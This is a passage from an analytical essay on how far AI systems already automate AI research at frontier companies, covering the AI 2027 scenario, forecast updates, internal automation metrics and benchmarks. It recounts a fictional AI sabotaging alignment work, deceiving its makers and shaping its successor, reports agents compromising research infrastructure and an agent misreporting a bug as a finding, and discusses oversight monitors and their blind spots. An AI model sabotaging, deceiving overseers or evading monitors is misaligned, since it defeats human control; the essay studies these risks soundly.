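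The October vote happens because Agent-4 gets caught. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that scan its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, leadership hesitates because a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government insists on a committee only after the leak. By then Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including its cybersecurity.

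In the AI 2027 race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, so its research is autonomous in practice even though the approvals remain in place.

In the AI 2027 "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English that people can read, and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. People can check the research again. They read the experiment reports and safety arguments and debate what to do next, but AIs still do all the coding and most of the intellectual work, and neither side on the committee proposes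 returning that work to people.

The order of events therefore fits the reading well, but the motives fit less well. OpenBrain builds Agent-1 for AI research because it hopes to set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. Once AI has taken over the coding, the company builds training exercises specifically to teach Agent-3 research taste, the last important human skill. OpenBrain automates research deliberately, though it never decides when autonomous research should begin.

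The cause of the change is also different. In the invented ten-step loop, people lost control because output grew faster than the time they had to check it. This happens at OpenBrain too, where people need several days and Agent-2's help to check what Agent-3 does in one day. But the staff lose their influence mainly because the models become better researchers than they are. The disaster in the race ending also depends on an AI, Agent-4, that deliberately deceives its makers. The argument for drift doesn't depend on such an AI, so someone who finds Agent-4 far-fetched could still expect research to become autonomous in much the same way.

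### Anthropic's three futures

A company that is actually automating its research has published a shorter set of scenarios. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures:

- **A stalled trend.** Larger models stop bringing large gains, or chips and electricity run short. The judgement of a great researcher might also turn out to require a new idea rather than more data and computing power. Anthropic considers this future unlikely, because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off so far.
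- **Compounding gains.** AI does most of the development work, while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here.
- **Full recursive self-improvement.** AI systems design and build their own successors, at a pace set mainly by the available computing power. People spend most of their effort overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI runs.

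In none of the three futures does someone choose to go from compounding gains to full self-improvement. If the trend stalls, a company may never be able to hand the last tasks to AI, so that choice doesn't arise. With compounding gains, people pick every direction and accept or reject every result, but they don't decide whether to keep this arrangement. Moving from there to full self-improvement depends on whether AI systems acquire research judgement. In its account of full self-improvement, Anthropic mentions only one possible halt, which the models themselves might make if they were "sufficiently wise".

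The essay discusses the human decision in a later part on policy, where Anthropic writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic wants the world to have the option to pause and promises to work on it, but the systems for verifying that other companies have stopped don't exist yet. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from something like compounding gains in March 2027 to something like full self-improvement in September, which would leave very little time to build those systems.

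### How the forecasts have moved

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI of this kind to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

Their estimates then moved later, and then earlier. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, released its *AI Futures Model* (2025) in December 2025. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In spring 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

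The group also checks the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. By August the range was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

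The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR had estimated how much AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic. Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

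Their methods give different dates. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and one version of the full model gives a median of February 2027. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. The forecasts have also moved by years within twelve months, which makes it hard to be confident in any particular date, though the latest move is to earlier dates.

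Lifland and colleagues describe a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The automated coder has a similar definition. Both rest on a hypothetical choice. A real company can keep both its people and its AI, so it can pass either milestone without making that choice or any other decision.

Some critics of the November update accept many of its claims about research but reject its claims about superintelligence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, and that AI may still lack the data to master other fields. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, having moved strongly towards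 expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the same issue on a podcast on 27 November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Their main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps it find the next. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is enough to expect this to continue for long, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in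 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

We can address the question of drift without settling much of this dispute, since research can become autonomous without getting much faster. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan.

### What a scenario can show about drift

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine but is less likely to be true than a vague claim. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true.

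AI 2027 shows a coherent path by which a company's staff can go from writing code to barely following the research. Each step has an ordinary business reason, and no one on the staff has to act maliciously. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which gave some help in spotting implausible steps.

AI 2027 does not establish how likely this path is, because where the decisions fall in the plot was a writing choice. OpenBrain's board could have voted in March 2027, when AI took over the coding, under the same assumptions about technology. Agent-4 could also have escaped detection, in which case nothing in the plot would have prompted a vote. Real developers have written thresholds for automated research into their safety policies, but no such threshold affects the plot. Checking the scenario's pace against events therefore tests its view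 of technology much better than its view of how companies make decisions.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and nobody deliberately slows it down. Its probabilities for 2027 therefore suggest how soon companies might have to decide about autonomous research, but not whether they will choose to wait.

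## How much AI research do AI systems already do inside the leading companies?

At Anthropic, AI leads about a quarter of the research and development work and does large parts of most of the rest. At OpenAI, agents run for about three working days for every day a person in the research organisation works. Anthropic found no task that AI does entirely alone, and OpenAI's agents still needed human help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed.

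Both companies measured themselves and have an interest in how the results look. The figures cover only these two companies, and Google DeepMind may divide its work quite differently.

### Anthropic's automation index

For its automation index, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic examined the July work records, workplace messages and other documents of a 20 percent sample of its staff. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from these records and grouped them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

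In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work (level 4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, so level 3 alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total. None of the work reached level 5 (full autonomy).

Anthropic also compared Claude's ratings with those of staff. Claude and a staff member chose exactly the same level 59 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for two staff members.

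People agreed with Claude more often than with each other, which can happen even if Claude has no special insight. Suppose half the staff would put a task at level 3, a quarter at level 2 and a quarter at level 4. Two staff members picked at random will agree 37.5 percent of the time, while a rater that always answers 3 will agree with a randomly picked staff member 50 percent of the time. Claude may just be good at giving the typical answer. If staff share a mistaken impression of how much they delegate, the typical answer will be mistaken too.

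Raters also match more often by chance when most tasks have the same level. If the rated tasks had the same mix of levels as the index, two raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree almost half the time. Claude's 59 percent is not much higher.

Some of the disagreement among staff probably reflects real differences in how they work. One researcher may ask an agent to build a whole evaluation while a colleague writes most of it by hand, so they can report different levels for the same task and both be correct.

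The 26 percent is therefore a rough figure that depends heavily on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". The rise since February is easier to believe. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a grader that was too generous in August was probably also too generous in February, when it still rated almost nothing as led by Claude.

The index combines work that Claude took over from people with work that exists only because of Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Jobs like this raise the share of work that Claude leads even if people keep doing everything they did before.

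### How closely people watch the agents

The automation levels don't measure how carefully people supervise the AI, but Anthropic published some figures on oversight alongside the index. One automated system checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in every 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

Another system reads transcripts of agents' completed work. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers.

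The low rate of blocking is good news only if the system catches most dangerous actions, because missing them would also keep the rate low. Anthropic could check by planting dangerous actions and counting how many get through. The transcript figures are more informative about people's role, because they imply that automated checks deal with about 2,000 transcripts for every flagged one a person reads. Staff also supervise their own agents during the working day, so human oversight isn't limited to those 50 transcripts. But staff can't read everything their agents write, so both kinds of oversight depend on a person or an automated system choosing what people look at.

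The third measurement in the publication is how Anthropic divides its computing power between developing models and safety research, based on the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of the chips is a poor measure of effort. The warning is reasonable, because testing a finished model for deception takes far less computing power than training it. For the same reason, nobody can use this measurement to tell whether safety research is keeping up with the automation of everything else.

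### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had reached this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

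The definition is less demanding than the name suggests, because it doesn't include a success rate and "under human direction" allows for a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which in research may well be the ones that need the most judgement.

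OpenAI wrote about the subject again on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were by then finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. An agent can therefore qualify as an intern and still fail at much of the engineering a frontier company depends on.

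The best-known number in the September post is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, as *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach therefore adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

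Individual researchers also differ widely from the average of 3.1. The median researcher used a little over $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, while each of the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, Udinmwen reports, some were using as much as $23,000 a day. If any research loops at OpenAI already nearly run by themselves, they probably belong to these heavy users. A few teams could hand over nearly all their work to AI while the average for the whole organisation stayed modest.

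OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the categories on Epoch AI's list of research tasks. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text. This fits the company's statement that people still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, halt or release a system.

However, the amount of text is a weak measure of who directs the research, because plans are short. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to test sparse attention, while the decision to give up on the idea takes one sentence. Planning would probably be a small fraction of what human researchers write, too. Agents can also influence the direction of research without writing plans. If an agent reports that an experiment failed, the researcher may well drop the idea, and OpenAI would count the report as analysis rather than planning. OpenAI doesn't say how often its researchers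 reject what agents recommend, which would be better evidence of whether people are in charge.

### Code and hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold, as described earlier.

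AI can write much more of a company's code without much effect on its research. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code. For example, someone who used to skip making a small tool for plotting results can now have one in minutes, which adds to AI's share of the code but changes the research little.

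Some evidence suggests that the extra code isn't junk. Wilmers and colleagues' study of employment at Anthropic followed employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters began adding much more code. Staff deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, though, so those who expected to benefit most may have started first. People also reverse only the changes they know to be bad, so the rate would miss any mistakes that nobody has noticed.

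The same study found that by August 2026, the agents that staff directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

These ratios may overstate or understate how much agents do. If the agent hours include the 80 percent of session time that agents spend waiting for a person, the company-wide ratio of active work falls from 6 to about 1.2. The research ratio falls from 19 to about 3.8, close to OpenAI's 3.1, assuming that research agents wait as much as the others. The apparent sixfold difference between the two companies could therefore come from how they count. However, the six-to-one figure leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Those agents matter most here because people are least involved in their work.

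| Figure | Why it may overstate AI's autonomy | Why it may understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August | Claude assigned the levels, and some of the work is new | Some teams may delegate much more than the typical team |
| Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May | People chose what to build and directed the work | It leaves out running experiments, fixing live systems and analysing results |
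| Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | More code isn't the same as more progress | Some of the most useful changes are only a few lines long |
| Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour in August | The hours may include waiting, and several agents may work on one problem | It leaves out fully autonomous agents |
| OpenAI used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Failed work counts as much as successful work | It misses some agent use, and an agent may do more in an hour than a person |

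Accounts of the Anthropic study also differ on when agents began to work more hours than people. 腾讯科技 puts it in March 2026, counting both autonomous agents and those that staff direct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on an article in the *Guardian*, puts it in May. The dates may differ because the accounts count different groups of agents. Either way, agents overtook people in the first half of 2026, around the same time as at OpenAI.

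Bot Mutiny also reports that some researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because the *Guardian* expected Anthropic to list on the stock market as soon as November. Investors may well like to hear that a company gets six hours of AI work for every hour it pays a person. But a company that wants regulators to trust it has reasons to play down how autonomous its research is and to report that people still make all the important choices. We should therefore be cautious about both Anthropic's large ratios and OpenAI's reassurance about human control.

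Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem of self-measurement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys about AI's benefits. People struggle to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, especially when they haven't worked without it for months.

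Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. They would monitor measurements such as the automation index, reducing the problem of Claude rating its own contribution.

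### Which tasks moved first?

In August 2025, most Anthropic staff in an internal study thought they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Coding was the first kind of work to shift to AI. At OpenAI, code for research and infrastructure was still the largest category of agent output in January 2026. By August 2026, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training and test runs.

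Researchers used to get technical help from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

Asking AI rather than a colleague for help with a broken script saves everyone time, but conversations between colleagues also let people find out what other teams were doing and notice when two teams had the same strange result. An Anthropic employee described something similar, writing that each small favour people no longer ask of each other is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Delegation can therefore remove an informal check that nobody had recognised.

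Staff next delegated work to Claude that had a clear goal but no set method. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks they gave it reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions, so the figure may be too high. Over the past year, however, staff also corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often.

Setting research direction has shifted to AI the least, although Claude is getting better at small decisions about direction. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour that sent the work off course. It showed several models only what had happened up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The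 best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

The test is biased against people, because Anthropic chose moments when human researchers had gone wrong. The comparison between models is fairer, since they all faced the same moments, and it suggests that models are getting better at deciding what to try next within a project. The test doesn't measure how well they choose projects, which is a different skill. In Anthropic's 2025 study, staff were already changing their minds about which tasks needed human "taste" as the models improved.

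Whether a task is delegated to AI seems to depend more on how easily someone can state it and check the result than on whether it requires judgement. OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks, which are engineering work, while Claude was making better next-step decisions than some researchers had made. Watching a training run for problems is easy to state and check. Deciding what a company should study next year is hard to check until the year is over, and both companies report that people still do it for now.

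### Has anyone decided on the total?

OpenAI says in a post that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision. It acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and says that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly described the main challenge as keeping people involved in the process once AI can do the research.

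The post doesn't record a decision about how much of today's research should be done by agents, or what share would be too much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend, with the company "delegating a growing share" of AI development to AI. Executives at either company may well have discussed the total in private. But Anthropic calculated its 26 percent figure by sampling records of work that staff had already handed over, and nothing suggests that it was ever a target or a limit.

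Anthropic has at least stated an outcome that delegation must not lead to. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." How much this rules out depends on what counts as oversight. About 50 flagged transcripts a week reach human reviewers, and one person could cite that figure to say that Anthropic's research has human oversight, while another could cite it to say that the oversight is mostly automated.

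People at these companies still stop work, and at OpenAI their decisions are more than a formality. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply.

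The next restriction, by contrast, left the total amount of this work almost unchanged. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and allowed it to run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but a 17.2 percent rise in chips assigned to other models made up for about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI concluded that researchers had found other uses for the computing power.

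## If AI can do each task, can it do the whole job?

An AI that can do each task can't necessarily do the whole job, because somebody also has to choose the tasks, fit the results together and notice when one of them is wrong. AI systems are still worse at this than good researchers, although they are improving at the parts that people have measured. For now, a company could hand most individual tasks to AI while its staff still directed the research.

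### What a list of tasks leaves out

In the sparse-attention experiment, an agent can write the attention code, train the model and report the scores. None of those tasks involves deciding whether the team should work on better training data instead. That decision depends on what other teams have found and how many chips the company will have next spring.

Coordination work also grows faster than the number of projects. If agents let a team run twenty projects instead of five, someone has to think about 190 pairs of projects that might duplicate or contradict each other, up from 10. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

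Some useful work never gets onto a list because nobody thinks of it as a task. OpenAI's office hours, for example, also let people compare notes across teams. An agent that fixes one team's script may not give them that chance.

Even tests that use real paid work have this gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, gives agents complete freelance projects, such as animations and web apps, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital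 Labor Automation*. That is fast progress on substantial projects, but in each one a client has already decided what to make.

Anthropic suggests that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

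I think this is partly right, because an agent can make up for poor judgement by running many cheap experiments. Suppose one idea in five works for an experienced researcher and one in twenty works for an agent. The agent can match the researcher by testing four times as many ideas. The extra tests are affordable if each takes an hour on a few chips, but if each takes a week on thousands of chips, the company will want the researcher to choose which ideas to test.

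### The last tenth of the work

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project instantaneous, the project still takes 10 hours. The team can then finish at most ten projects in the time one used to take, unless the other 10 hours of work get faster too.

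| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole job if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does its tasks instantly, raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten, as much as going from zero to 90 percent. The last few tasks are therefore the most valuable to automate. If setting research direction is among them, a company will feel the most pressure to hand it over to AI when its researchers do almost nothing else. When 90 percent of the work is automated, a researcher who used to spend a tenth of the week on direction spends the whole week on it and makes ten times as many decisions.

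OpenAI expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. This is a good reason to doubt that research will speed up as much as coding has. But the remaining work may not stay with people, since a company can remove a human bottleneck by delegating that task to AI too.

### Twenty steps in a row

Even without a human bottleneck, an agent has to finish a long project without making a serious mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described agents that often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single action. Models have improved a lot since then, but small error rates still add up over many steps.

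Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and one uncorrected mistake spoils the project. A project of twenty steps then succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. A project of a hundred steps succeeds only 13 percent of the time. Checking the work and trying again can change this a lot:

| What happens to mistakes | Chance that a twenty-step project succeeds |
|---|---|
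| Nobody checks anything | 67 percent |
| A check after each step catches 90 percent of mistakes, and the agent repeats the step until it passes | 96 percent |
| The same, but the check is blind to half of the agent's mistakes | 80 percent |
| Nobody checks the steps, but the agent makes three separate attempts and a perfect test picks out any success | 96 percent |

These figures assume that mistakes are random, so a second attempt has the same 98 percent chance of success as the first. But if the agent has misunderstood something, it may repeat the mistake every time. The check can then detect the mistake, but a person has to fix it. In this example, each project would need a person's help about 0.36 times on average, so the invented team from earlier, which runs 200 experiments a week, would get about 72 requests for help a week.

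Mistakes along the way matter much less when there is a reliable test of the final result, because an agent can make many attempts and keep the best. Otherwise, somebody has to check the steps, and it matters a lot whether the checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent. AI therefore doesn't need to be nearly perfect to run a research loop alone, but it does need a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones.

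### A research project with a score

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors, which came up at the start, shows how much agents can do when they have such a test. They had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

(result − weak supervisor's own score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak supervisor's own score)

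Suppose the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80 with correct answers. The two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6. The agents recovered 97 percent, which would be 79.4.

The comparison is uneven because the agents ran for 800 hours, while two people working for about a week put in roughly 80. But the agents' computing power cost only about $22.50 an hour, and Anthropic can run many agents at once, so a company choosing between agents and people would probably not care much about the difference in hours.

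People's choice of problem helped the agents more. The question had a known floor and ceiling, and every attempt produced a score. Most research questions aren't like that, and people had to use judgement to turn a vague worry about supervision into a measurable gap. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-size models, so the agents could almost close the gap on the score without settling the question Anthropic cared about, which is how to supervise real models. This doesn't show that agents are worse than human researchers, who often have the same trouble with small experiments.

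The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can run a loop within limits that people set, but weak evidence about whether AI can set those limits itself.

### Picking the next step

Researchers make many decisions about what to try next that fall between running an experiment and choosing a research programme. In Anthropic's next-step test, a judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, but this was at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

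The two results allow a rough estimate of how often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work. If a share *w* of the researcher's decisions are wrong turns, the model would win 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of the time. With one wrong turn in four decisions, that comes to 31 percent. The model would win more than half the time only if wrong turns made up over 68 percent of the researcher's decisions.

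A model could still be very useful as a second opinion, since it often suggests a better idea when a researcher has gone wrong. But researchers don't know at the time that they have gone wrong, so deciding when to follow the model's advice takes some of the judgement that the advice is meant to replace.

Both figures also depend on hindsight, because the judge was shown how each session ended. The researcher's choice had caused trouble in the first set and worked in the second, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions. This probably makes the models look too good in the first set and too bad in the second. A fairer test would try both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion and compare the results, but it would take more work.

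### Work that no program can mark

METR tried to test more of this judgement in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evidence on the public models. The updated tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

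AI is still improving very fast at tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, in seven or eight months models could finish tasks that take a person a working month, and in about twenty months, tasks that take a working year.

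The estimate of a week could be well off without shifting the dates much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error would shift the dates by about four months.

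The models did much worse on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is a normal part of its own researchers' work. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have improved even at designing evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a competent design is no use to METR if nobody needs the evaluation, so the models may fall short in choosing the question rather than in the work that follows.

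Two grades a year apart are too few to project a trend with confidence. Faisal notes that METR has few judgement tasks, and that most of the human times in the new tests are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. If so, outsiders may be able to predict to within a few months when AI will manage a month-long coding project, but have very little idea when it will be able to choose which project to work on.

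Data from inside the companies suggest the same. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the difference by comparing the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in real use with the length that METR's chart would suggest for the same models. The chart's length was 33 times the real-world length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Faisal gives the real-world lengths as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

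Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean staff can hand over tasks that long and expect the AI to succeed. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80 percent cut-off. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. An agent would then have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which might push its measured horizon down to a few minutes. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. His comparison is better evidence of how messy research tasks are than of exactly how long a task AI can do.

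### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could take over its employees' work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task he gave it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to tasks the organisation does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch AI then marked the work against the requirements it applies to its own staff.

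The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call this "still a failed task", since they would reject or revise work of this quality from a person. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so AI may be less than 65 percent of the way to doing the job. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

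One of the mistakes is especially relevant to the research loop. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

This bug was harder to catch than one that crashes the program, because it produced a plausible result. In an autonomous loop, the next agent might design an experiment to explain the finding, and another might build on the explanation. Rerunning the experiment with the same limit would seem to confirm the finding. People make such mistakes too, but a colleague who asked why a fifth of the answers were blank would probably have found this one in minutes.

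In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None met the employee standard, even though those two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

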